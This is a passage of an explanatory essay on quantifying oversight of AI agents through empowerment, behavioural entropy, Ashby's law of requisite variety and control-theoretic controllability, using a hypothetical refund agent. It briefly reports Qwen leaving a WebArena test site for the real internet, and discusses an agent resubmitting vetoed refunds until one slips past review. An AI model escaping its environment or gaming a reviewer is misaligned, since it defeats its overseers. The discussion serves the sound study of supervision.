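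They then tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. GPT-4o had the highest estimated empowerment, from 0.46 bits on a shop's administration pages to 0.71 on a copy of Reddit. On three of the four sites, empowerment correlated strongly (0.83 to 0.94) with discounted reward, a measure of task success that gives less credit to slow solutions. On the fourth, a shopping site, the two were unrelated, possibly because the tasks there depended on reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. The discounting also matters, because o3 completed a larger share of its tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites but took more steps on most of them, and its empowerment was lower on all four.

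Two of the cases where the method failed to predict success are relevant to supervision. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen performed poorly but had fairly high empowerment, because in 43 of 106 runs it left the test site for the outside internet, mostly for the real Reddit. The estimate was misleading as a forecast of success, but a supervisor would have wanted to know that Qwen was leaving the site. The other case comes from the retail tasks in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks much like the refund agent's. The models passed only 3 to 7 percent of these tasks, and the smaller models had higher empowerment than the larger ones. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls, and each call produced a different error message, which the method counted as an effect. A refund agent that kept requesting impossible refunds could raise its empowerment in the same way.

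Song and colleagues' most relevant experiment for oversight involved passwords. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find the credentials on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The method didn't need a list of dangerous actions, so Song and colleagues suggest it might point reviewers to the moments when an agent gains new powers. However, they compared their estimates only with task success. No reviewer took part, and they didn't record interventions or reviewing time.

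### The entropy of the states an agent visits

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, start from how an agent behaves. They define an agent's control as

control = H_max − H

where H is the entropy of the states the agent is expected to visit and H_max is the highest value that entropy could take. The control in question belongs to the agent, not to its supervisor. An agent that wanders at random has almost none, and one that always follows the same short path has a lot.

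The paper illustrates the idea with a grid on which an agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal. Some cells are pits, which trap the agent until the episode ends. The agent's risk is the probability that it falls into a pit. On a grid of 25 cells, H_max is 4.6 bits. An agent that takes a fixed path through five cells, including the goal, visits each equally often, so H is 2.3 bits and its control is also 2.3 bits.

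They argue from the definitions, without reporting any trial runs, that more control means less risk. They measure an agent's control only on grids where it is very likely to reach the goal. Since H_max is fixed, more control on those grids must mean less entropy. In their view, less entropy means the agent is less likely to leave the successful path, and so less likely to enter a pit.

The last step doesn't always hold. Suppose one agent alternates between two safe five-cell paths that share only their start and goal. Its entropy is 2.9 bits and its control is 1.7. Another always takes the same path, but slips into a pit on its last move once in a hundred episodes. If an episode lasts 20 steps, its control is about 2.2, so the more dangerous agent has more control.

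Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure control only on grids that the agent can solve. Without this restriction, an agent that stepped straight into a pit beside its starting cell and stayed there would have a control of 4.4, close to the maximum. However, they average risk over all grids. An agent could therefore be perfectly steady on the grids it solves and walk into a pit on every other one.

Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), later ran experiments in SafeLife, a richer grid world in which agents build patterns out of living cells. They recorded how much damage each agent did to existing patterns that its instructions didn't mention, on a scale from 0 (no disturbance) to 1 (everything destroyed). They also recorded how much of the grid each agent explored, but they didn't measure entropy. DQN and PPO in the table are standard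 methods for training agents with rewards.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Exploration rate | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, 5 million training steps | 4% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| PPO, 5 million training steps | 68% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 30 million training steps | 71% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Random actions | 10% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The random agent did by far the most damage, and PPO agents did more damage when they explored more, which fits the idea that wandering is dangerous. But the least harmful agent was also one of the least useful. Burden and colleagues found that PPO agents did the most damage in episodes where they earned a middling reward, and suspect that the agent only partly knew what to do in those episodes.

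### Predictable but wrong

Suppose the refund agent pays $50 to everybody who complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. Its behaviour has zero entropy, so by this definition its control is perfect, even though it loses money on every false claim. Burden and Hernández-Orallo anticipate this objection, writing that acting deliberately can reduce risk when the system's goals are aligned with safety standards, but that deliberately unaligned actions come with no guarantee. But a large part of a supervisor's job is to find out whether the agent has the right aim.

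A good refund agent would have a higher entropy, since it would pay different amounts to different customers. To separate the agent's inconsistency from the variety of its cases, the shop could run it several times on the same complaint. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, which they answered by searching a set of documents. When a model followed at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs, its most common answer was right 82 to 87 percent of the time. When it followed four or more, accuracy fell to between 41 and 65 percent. Harder questions explain much of the gap, but a smaller link between consistency and accuracy remained for three of the four models after Mehta allowed for difficulty.

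Predictability is thus some evidence that an agent is right, but it helps least with the most consistent agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent of the four, and 61 percent of its errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these consistent errors were correct answers that the automatic scoring failed to recognise. A clerk who reviewed only the cases where repeated runs disagreed would miss most of such an agent's mistakes. But a consistent mistake may be easy to fix once someone notices it. A clerk who saw ten $50 refunds in a row would soon become suspicious, and one new rule might stop them all.

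The entropy also depends on which part of the behaviour the shop compares. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks and found that they mostly chose the same tools in the same order (average agreement 0.87) but varied more in what they entered into those tools (0.69). The refund agent's input includes the amount of money, so an entropy calculated from tool names could be low even if the refunds varied a great deal.

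*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of failure by dividing a model's error into bias, a consistent tendency towards a wrong result, and variance, the scatter between runs. On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This gives Burden and Hernández-Orallo some support, because a steadier agent might avoid many of its errors on long tasks. But calculating the bias requires a correct answer to compare with, and the shop has none for a new complaint until somebody has judged the case.

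### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment is designed to exclude an agent's behaviour. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare calculating it to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The refund agent that pays everybody $50 has the same empowerment, 6.2 bits, as one that judges each case carefully, because both have the same tools and payment server. The shop can calculate this figure before launch, but it needs trial runs to estimate the entropy of an agent's behaviour. *Active Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise called "true empowerment", which would cover only what an agent can do given its goals. Goals narrow the actions an agent might take, so they also reduce its empowerment under this measure. Using this measure for oversight assumes that someone already knows the agent's goals.

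In a deterministic world the two measures are closely related. Over a single step, the entropy of the outcomes an agent produces can't exceed its empowerment, since empowerment is the largest value that entropy could have. If H_max covers the outcomes within the agent's reach, then

control = empowerment − entropy of actual outcomes

On $40 orders, the refund agent's mix of lookups, standard emails, full refunds and handovers had an entropy of 1.75 bits. Each of those four actions has a different result, so the outcomes have the same entropy and the agent's control is 4.4 bits. If the shop raises the server's limit from $50 to $200 and the agent behaves as before, its empowerment rises to 7.8 bits and its control to 6.0. The agent would now be safer on the argument that more control means less risk, although a single mistake could cost four times as much. Burden and Hernández-Orallo treat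 H_max as fixed and suggest that control may need adjusting when H_max varies between problems. A shop that used their measure to compare agents with different permissions would have to make that adjustment itself.

The measures can also rank the same agents in opposite orders. In Song and colleagues' τ-bench tests, empowerment correlated with task success at 0.71, while the entropy of visited states correlated with it at −0.71. The negative correlation arose partly because the weaker models made a greater variety of invalid calls. But each correlation is based on only six combinations of model and task type.

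## How many responses a supervisor needs

The measures so far describe only the agent. The law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), also takes the supervisor into account. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable possibilities, such as the actions an agent might take or the responses open to its supervisor. His law gives the minimum number of responses a regulator, here the supervisor, needs to keep the results within a given range.

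### Ashby's table game

Ashby derives the law from a game between two players, D and R. D supplies the disturbances, and R is a regulator who wants a particular outcome. Both can see a table. D chooses a row, R sees that choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. In Ashby's first example, R wants outcome *a*:

| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
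| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get the winning outcome, *a*, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could also force *b* every time, or *c* every time. Without the third column, γ, R can still get *a* against disturbances 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 will lead to *b* or *c*.

Now suppose there are 20 disturbances and four responses, and that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. This condition means that no outcome appears twice in the same column. An outcome can then appear at most four times in the whole table, once per column, so it can deal with at most four rows. R has to accept some outcome in each of the 20 rows, so there must be at least 20 / 4 = 5 different outcomes. With r disturbances and c responses, under the same condition,

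number of outcomes ≥ r / c

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

In the example, the disturbances have 4.3 bits of variety and the responses have 2, which leaves at least 2.3 bits in the outcomes. Doubling the number of responses can at best halve the number of outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, R needs as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer whose 20 subjects all differ in brightness and distance. The camera needs at least 20 settings for every picture to come out equally sharp and well exposed.

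The formula gives only a lower limit on the number of outcomes, and R may not be able to reach it. Ashby illustrates the proof with a table of nine disturbances and three responses, for which the limit is three outcomes. R can't get below five in this table, because few of the outcomes appear in more than one or two rows.

Ashby points out that the law doesn't depend on experiment, since it is a fact about how a table can be filled in, and no new machine could overturn it. But we can't tell from the mathematics whether a real agent and its supervisor meet the condition about repeated outcomes. If they don't, the supervisor may need far fewer responses.

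### When one response is enough for many disturbances

Ashby extends the law to cases where the condition fails. If each response gives the same outcome for k disturbances, the limit becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R

With 20 disturbances and four responses, setting k = 5 lowers the minimum number of outcomes from five to one. Ashby contrasts a tortoise with a fencer who wears no armour. The shell protects the tortoise from many kinds of bites and blows without the tortoise changing what it does, while the fencer has to meet each thrust with the right parry. A ceiling on refunds works like the shell, and a clerk who judges each case is more like the fencer.

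In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), Heylighen and Joslyn write that a controller does not always need as much variety as the disturbances it faces. People often quote the law in a stronger form that does require this, but that form "does not hold in general", they write, because it ignores buffering, such as a shell provides. They give the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. Those two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in a complicated environment.

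Having many responses is also useless unless the regulator matches them to the disturbances. Ashby shows this with a version of the law that uses entropy, which can be written as

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R | D)]

where E is the outcome and the part in brackets is the mutual information between disturbance and response. A clerk who picks at random from 20 responses has 4.3 bits of variety, but the mutual information is zero, so the clerk does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about the outcome.

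### What information is worth to a controller

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a sharper result about information. They compare a controller that acts without looking at the system (open-loop control) with one that first measures it (closed-loop control). If X is the system's state before the controller acts and C is the controller's state, then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

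Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in the system's entropy with measurement, ΔH_open is the largest reduction any action could achieve without measurement, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has about the system. Each bit of information can therefore reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than the best open-loop control could.

A longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves this. Once the controller has its measurement, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller that starts with less uncertainty, H(X | C) instead of H(X). Its action can remove at most ΔH_open of what remains. The total reduction is therefore at most ΔH_open plus the information gained from the measurement, H(X) − H(X | C). The proof requires ΔH_open to be the largest reduction open-loop control can achieve from any starting probabilities,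 because a measurement may leave the controller with probabilities quite different from the original ones.

Their simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or switch it. A clerk who can allow or block an agent's refund proposals is in the same position. Suppose the agent proposes a refund for every complaint, and half the complaints are justified. Each proposal is then equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Allowing a proposal leaves the decision unchanged. Blocking it corrects a wrong decision but also makes a right one wrong, because a customer with a good claim gets nothing.

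If the clerk doesn't read the complaints, half the decisions will be wrong whatever the clerk does, so ΔH_open is zero. A clerk who reads every complaint and always judges it correctly has 1 bit of information and removes the 1 bit of uncertainty. A clerk who misjudges one complaint in ten has only 0.53 bits of information. That clerk's decisions are right 90 percent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the minimum the formula allows.

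The same clerk would add errors if the agent were more accurate. Suppose 98 percent of the proposed refunds are right. Out of 1,000 proposals, the clerk would stop 18 of the 20 wrong ones but also block 98 of the 980 right ones, raising the error rate from 2 to 10 percent. The clerk's review might still be worthwhile if a wrong payment cost the shop far more than a wrong refusal. Otherwise the shop would do better to run the agent without review, or to let the clerk block only the most obviously wrong proposals.

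The formula measures uncertainty, and low uncertainty isn't always good. A clerk who misjudged every complaint would also reduce uncertainty to zero, because every decision would be wrong. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, and say that control takes more than that.

### The argument that people must lose control

Ashby thought his law would matter most where a small regulator faces a very large system. A regulator with fixed capacity can't get past the law's limit by rearranging its parts, so an ecologist or an economist may have to choose which problems to leave alone. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together send about 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the enemy's total variety, so the general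 can't fully counter the enemy's moves.

A similar argument suggests that AI systems will eventually need more decisions from people than people can make, even if the systems are completely honest and ask for help whenever they are unsure. People can make only a limited number of decisions in an hour. As AI systems become more complex and do more of the world's work, they will run into more situations that call for different decisions. Once there are too many to handle, people would have to think much faster or give up control.

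The weak point is the assumption that a more complex system needs a greater variety of decisions from people. Ashby explicitly denies that size itself makes a system hard to regulate. He thinks the main difficulty is usually the variety of disturbances, which tends to grow with size but doesn't have to. A shop that gets ten times as many complaints may still get the same few kinds, so the clerk will need more time but not necessarily a greater range of responses.

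Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the law more carefully. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Requisite variety is one of their four conditions for control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough agreement between a system's goals and those of its parts. They also distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety), and argue that the law applies to effective variety. A clerk's power to block refunds therefore doesn't count if the clerk never uses it.

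Chin and colleagues also take time into account. A company that can easily answer one request for information may miss its legal deadline if a thousand arrive at once. AI can cause such surges, for example by making fake evidence easy to produce while checking it still takes courts a lot of work. But it can also give people more ways to respond, as when a navigation system makes a truck driver's job easier. They treat AI overwhelming every human system as an extreme scenario. They also think that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, much as a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep.

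This account is more realistic than the pessimistic argument, but it uses "variety" more loosely than Ashby did. Chin and colleagues count the power of a heater and the length of a fire hose as variety. In Ashby's sense, a powerful heater that can only be on or off has the same variety as a weak one with the same two settings. Their version can help explain why a supervisor might fail, but it doesn't provide a quantity for Ashby's formula, so it can't be used to calculate how many responses the supervisor needs.

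### Allowing or blocking each action

A supervisor rarely needs to hold an agent to a single outcome. Ashby divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a regulator succeeds if every outcome is acceptable. If the five outcomes in the example with 20 disturbances are all harmless, four responses may be enough.

The refund agent needs even fewer. Suppose that nothing it proposes takes effect until the clerk has either allowed or blocked it:

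| The agent proposes | If the clerk allows it | If the clerk blocks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A justified refund | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| An unjustified refund | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| An accurate email | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| An email revealing another customer's address | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

Every row contains an acceptable outcome, so two responses are enough, however many refunds and emails the table includes. When the agent writes its own emails, it has 1,560 bits of choice, and the clerk can still handle every email with a 1-bit decision. This doesn't contradict Ashby's law, because each column now repeats the same outcomes many times.

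Ashby describes a telephone exchange that works in much the same way. A selector tries each line in turn, detecting only whether it is busy, and stops at the first free one. This works for any pattern of busy lines, provided at least one is free. He also shows more generally that a regulator can act as a "vetoer", which prevents a system from settling in any state outside the acceptable set.

The pessimistic argument therefore doesn't follow from the law alone. A clerk who can veto proposals makes one decision per proposal, so the workload depends on how many proposals arrive and how long each takes to judge.

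A veto works only if blocking an action leaves things in a safe state. The shop can hold a refund until tomorrow, but an autopilot in gusty weather has to keep correcting the plane's yaw, pitch and roll. Blocking its commands would leave the plane uncontrolled, so a supervisor would need to be able to fly it.

Harm can also build up over several actions that look acceptable one at a time. On a $40 order, a $30 refund may be reasonable, but two would exceed what the customer paid. A clerk who sees each proposal separately could allow both. To prevent this, the table would need rows for whole sequences of actions, and the clerk would need to know what had already happened.

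Letting the agent try again after a veto also gives a bad proposal more chances to get through. Suppose the clerk wrongly allows one bad proposal in ten, and the agent keeps submitting new versions of an unjustified refund. If the clerk's mistakes are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten versions will get through. A selector in a telephone exchange doesn't have this problem, because it reliably detects whether a line is free.

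### Knowing what to block, and in time

The clerk can only allow or block an action, so most of the clerk's work is finding out which response is right. Touchette and Lloyd's result shows why adding responses wouldn't help much. With only these two, any reduction in uncertainty has to come from what the clerk knows about the complaint. If the customer sends no photograph and the courier keeps no records, the clerk may be unable to learn whether a mug arrived broken, which would make the agent's actions hard to judge even though they are easy to block.

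Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its hidden state from what they observe. For a clerk, this depends partly on whether finding out is worth the time. A phone call to the customer might settle the matter, but could take more time than the refund justifies.

The information also has to arrive in time to prevent harm. Chin and colleagues describe the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck in 2018 as she crossed a road in Arizona. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path. If it had identified her correctly, two responses, braking and driving on, might have been enough.

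The time available to supervise an AI agent depends partly on the design. A shop can delay every payment by a day, which gives the clerk time to read the complaints but also makes honest customers wait. An agent that trades shares or defends a computer network may lose most of its value if it has to wait for a person.

### Making the supervisor's job smaller

Ashby suggests several remedies for a regulator with too little capacity. One is to lower the standard, which he calls a somewhat trivial solution. Another is to make the regulator bigger, for example by hiring more clerks. The one that interests him most is to find a constraint, meaning a pattern that makes the disturbances less varied than they seem. Suppose the shop sells four products and each could arrive with any of five faults, which makes 20 combinations. If each product only ever has one particular fault, only four combinations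 occur, and four responses can deal with them. But the clerk has to trust the pattern to continue, and a new supplier could break it.

The shop can also constrain what the agent may do. If the payment server accepts only refunds of the exact price, the clerk no longer has to check for overpayments. But Chin and colleagues point out that constraining a system also reduces its ability to deal with its surroundings. A customer who bought six mugs and received one broken should get a partial refund, which the agent can no longer issue. The clerk would have to handle the case instead, which would use up some of the time the rule saved.

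Summaries reduce the clerk's reading without restricting the agent. Ashby gives an example in which a summary loses no information. A system moves among four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and an observer records both *a* and *d* as X. The two can still be told apart because *a* always leads to *b* or *c*, while *d* always leads to *a* or *d*. An X followed by another X must therefore have been *d*, and any other X must have been *a*. The original and recorded sequences both have an entropy of 0.92 bits per step.

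A summary of the refund agent's work could similarly leave out the price of each order if the clerk can look it up from the order number. But a summary that describes every complaint as "item damaged" removes the details that distinguish true claims from false ones, and the clerk can't recover them from the summary. The clerk also has to trust whoever writes the summary. If the agent summarises its own cases, a complaint the agent misunderstood will probably look reasonable.

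The third option is to automate the review. Ashby notes that when disturbances recur, a person can either regulate the system directly or build a machine that does so indefinitely. He imagines a heated water bath that is disturbed 400 times in a year, each time in one of three ways. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a machine can handle them all with three rules, one for each disturbance, which its designer supplies only once. This is a strong reply to the pessimistic argument, because the amount people have to communicate can stay small while the system runs for years.

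Such a rule is easy to write for overpayments but much harder to write for recognising a justified complaint. A shop would probably use a second language model to judge complaints, and that model would also make mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong refund in 2 percent of cases and the reviewing model misses one wrong refund in ten. If their errors are independent, 0.2 percent of cases will end in a wrong payment. If the same misleading complaints fool both models, the figure could stay close to 2 percent. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies' models accounted for 88 percent of businesses' paid use of language models in 2025, and warn that this concentration could cause many systems to fail together.

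Relying on automated review may also make people worse at checking it. Chin and colleagues describe trials in which participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it. These participants solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. A clerk who rarely judges complaints might lose skill in the same way, though short trials with fractions are weak evidence about experienced staff.

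The shop therefore needs a way to check the reviewing model without redoing all its work. Random checks would be slow, since the clerk would have to reread about 500 approved cases to find one wrong refund the model had missed. Planting 100 false complaints would reveal about ten misses much sooner, but only for the kinds of false complaint the shop had thought to invent.

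## Controllability in control theory

Ashby's law concerns how many responses a supervisor has. Control theory, the mathematics engineers use to control aircraft, power stations and robots, also covers where those responses act. When a supervisor intervenes at one point, whether the effect reaches the rest of the system depends on how its parts are connected.

Control theorists write a system's state as a list of numbers. For a car on a straight road, these could be its position, speed and acceleration. The inputs are the numbers that somebody outside the system can set. In a linear system, each state changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the states and the inputs:

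dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of n state variables and u is the list of inputs. The matrix A contains the weights with which the state variables affect one another, and B contains the weights with which the inputs affect the state variables. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) calls a system controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any starting state to any target state in finite time.

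### Kalman's rank test

In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for this property. It starts with the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

B shows which states the inputs affect directly, AB shows their effect through one connection, A²B through two, and so on. The system is controllable if and only if the matrix [B AB A²B … Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent.

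A car's acceleration, speed and position form a chain of three integrators, which are quantities whose rate of change equals their input. Acceleration is the input to speed, and speed is the input to position. If a driver sets only how quickly the acceleration changes, then with the states in that order, B is (1, 0, 0), AB is (0, 1, 0) and A²B is (0, 0, 1). These columns are independent, so the rank is 3 and the driver can control all three states through one input.

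Suppose two perfectly insulated rooms share a single unit that heats or cools both equally. Each room's temperature integrates the same input, and neither room affects the other. B is (1, 1) and AB is (0, 0), so the rank is only 1. If one room starts three degrees warmer, it stays three degrees warmer whatever the unit does. This system has fewer states than the car but needs more inputs to be controllable.

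The shop could have the same problem. Suppose its refund agent has paid one customer $10 too little and another the right amount. If the clerk can only issue the same credit to both customers, the $10 gap will remain. The clerk needs a second input, such as access to one customer's account.

Real rooms lose heat, which changes the result. Suppose the first room's temperature difference from outdoors halves every 42 minutes and the second room's halves every 21 minutes. With rates measured per hour, B is (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −2). These are independent, so one unit can now control both rooms. To make the first room one degree warmer than outdoors and leave the second at the outdoor temperature, the unit can quickly heat both by four degrees and wait 42 minutes. The rooms are then two degrees and one degree above outdoors, and the unit cools both by one degree.

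### The energy needed to reach a state

The rank test gives only a yes or no. If the second room loses heat just 1 percent faster than the first, the two columns are still independent, so the system passes. But to produce the same one-degree difference by the same method, the unit would have to heat both rooms by about 273 degrees, wait an hour, and then cool both by 100.

The controllability Gramian measures this difficulty. For a control period of length T, it is

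W(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(At) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt

where e^(At)B is the effect that a short burst of input still has after a time t. The Gramian adds up these effects, so it is large in directions where the input moves the state easily and small where it hardly moves it at all. Starting from zero, the minimum energy needed to reach a state x is

E = xᵀ W(T)⁻¹ x

"Energy" here means the square of the input, added up over time. In many systems it is only a measure of effort. For the two rooms, with unlimited time, the formula gives:

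| Second room's heat loss | Energy to warm both rooms by 1 degree | Energy to warm only the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as fast as the first room's | 6 | 18 |
| 1 percent faster | 4 | About 81,000 |

A chain of integrators can also be hard to steer. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, point out that such a chain passes Kalman's test as clearly as possible at any length, but its Gramian gets closer to having no inverse as the chain grows. With three integrators, moving the last state by one unit in one second and returning the others to zero takes an energy of 720. With five it takes about 25 million, and with ten about 6 × 10²¹. Allowing more time greatly reduces the energy. With two seconds instead of one, the three-integrator chain needs only 22.5.

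The number of states doesn't determine the energy either. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, studied stable networks in which every connection works equally in both directions. In these networks, the energy grows exponentially with the size of the network if the number of control points stays fixed, but it can stay constant if the control points are a fixed fraction of the network. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, describes a ring whose connections are stronger in one direction than the other. A controller can steer this ring from a single point, and the energy needed stays within a fixed limit however large the ring becomes.

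### Observability

To choose the right input, a controller usually has to know the current state. Sensors provide only certain outputs, y = Cx, where C describes what they measure. The system is observable if a controller that knows the equations and the inputs can work out the whole state from these outputs over time. A test like Kalman's checks this by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix, which must have n linearly independent rows.

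Observability and controllability are duals. Liu and Barabási explain that a linear network is observable from a given set of points exactly when the same network, with every connection reversed, is controllable from those points. In the case of the car, a sensor that tracks position is enough, because changes in position reveal the speed and changes in speed reveal the acceleration. A sensor that measures only acceleration isn't enough, because it reads zero both when the car is parked and when it is cruising at a steady speed. The single input and the single sensor therefore have to be at opposite ends of the chain.

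Extra controls can't make up for missing sensors. Suppose the clerk can adjust any customer's account but sees only the total paid out each day. If the agent pays one customer $10 too much and another $10 too little, the total is still right, so the clerk has no reason to correct either account.

Observability is also a matter of degree. Suppose a thermometer shows only the average temperature of the two leaky rooms. If one room loses heat 1 percent faster than the other, an observer could in principle work out both temperatures from how the average falls, but a small reading error would make the answer useless.

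Liu and Barabási describe how to find where sensors are needed using only a diagram of which quantities affect which. In their example of a chemical system with 11 substances, measuring three well-chosen ones is enough to work out the rest. If a reaction produces a substance that doesn't affect anything else, a sensor must measure that substance directly, because no other measurement depends on it. Similarly, if nothing in the shop's accounts depends on an email that the refund agent sends to an outsider, the clerk has to read the email itself.

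*Controllable AI* (2026), which applies control theory to generative models, describes the oversight of autonomous agents in similar terms. The overseer can act only through interventions and sees only a readout, not the agent's internal state. The agent's messages and tool calls are the obvious readout, but two agents that have produced the same messages might still act differently next.

### Counting driver nodes in a network

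Kalman's test needs the numbers in A and B, which are rarely known for large networks such as cells or power grids. Structural controllability, which C.-T. Lin introduced in 1974, can be checked with only a map of which parts affect which. This works because if some choice of connection strengths makes the network controllable, almost every choice does.

According to Lin's theorem, only two things can prevent this. One is a node (a part of the network) that no input can reach. The other is a group of nodes that has more members than there are nodes and inputs feeding into it, like the two insulated rooms with their single unit. Liu and Barabási compare the second case to two subordinates who share one superior and so can't be steered independently.

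In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks*, used this theorem to count how many separate input signals a network needs. They call the nodes that receive these signals driver nodes. Their method looks for a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node. Each node at the end of one of these links can be steered through the node before it, and every other node needs a signal of its own. With N nodes and M links in the maximum matching, the number of driver nodes is

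N_D = max(N − M, 1)

A chain of four nodes needs one driver because all three of its links can be in the matching. If one central node instead points to the other three, only one link can be in the matching, so the network needs three drivers.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Links | Share of nodes that are drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
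| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 12,873 | 96.5% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 5,855 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 2,345 | 16.5% |
| Trust among users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 948,464 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 2,228 | 1.3% |

The Slashdot network had more than 18 times as many nodes as the yeast network but needed fewer drivers, about 3,700 compared with 4,300. The manufacturing company's network needed only one. Gene networks as a group needed drivers at about 80 percent of their nodes. Several social networks needed very few, although two other networks of trust between website users needed them at more than half of their nodes.

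The number of links at each node explained most of these differences. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing links, the driver count usually changed little. Sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links needed the most drivers. If this result applied to groups of AI agents, a company could estimate how many separate controls it needed by mapping which agents send work to which.

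### Why the driver count is disputed

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, accept the mathematics but object to an assumption in the model. Unless the data include a link from a node to itself, the model assumes that the node keeps its state until something else changes it. In real networks, nodes usually change on their own. Proteins break down, for example, and a neuron's activity returns to its normal level when no signals arrive.

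Mathematically, this gives every node a link to itself. These self-links form a complete matching, so the formula now gives one driver for any network. Cowan and colleagues' simplest proof is like the leaky rooms example with any number of rooms. They set all the links between nodes to zero, let each node decay at a different rate, and connect one signal to every node.

In their later review, Liu and Barabási show that the result holds only if those rates differ. If every node has identical dynamics, the number of drivers is the same as if they had no dynamics. Two rooms that lose heat equally fast still can't be controlled separately through one unit. The number of drivers therefore depends on details that a map of the links leaves out.

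Changing what the model describes can reverse its results. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) treats each node as a switchboard that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Liu and Barabási report that in this model the drivers tend to be nodes with many outgoing links, and uneven networks are easier to control. In the original model, drivers tended not to be highly connected nodes, and uneven networks were harder to control. The 2011 paper also points out that a single driver signal may have to be connected to every node, so a system that needs only one signal can still need a lot of wiring.

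A controller that can bring a system to a state can't always hold it there. The single heating unit can bring the two leaky rooms to one degree and zero degrees above the outdoor temperature, but it can't keep them there. If it runs at a constant level, the first room always ends up twice as far above the outdoor temperature as the second. Cowan and colleagues note that a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as quantities it has to hold steady. This limit probably matters more for oversight than the driver count, since a supervisor usually wants to keep quantities such as spending and error rates within bounds, not bring them to a chosen value for a moment.

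Cowan and colleagues conclude that it is more useful to ask whether a system is "almost uncontrollable" or almost unobservable. Sun and Motter used simulations to show how much this can matter. They generated random networks in which every node had its own dynamics, so that all the networks passed Kalman's test with a single driver. They then calculated the minimum-energy input and checked whether it brought the network to within a millionth of a unit of its target.

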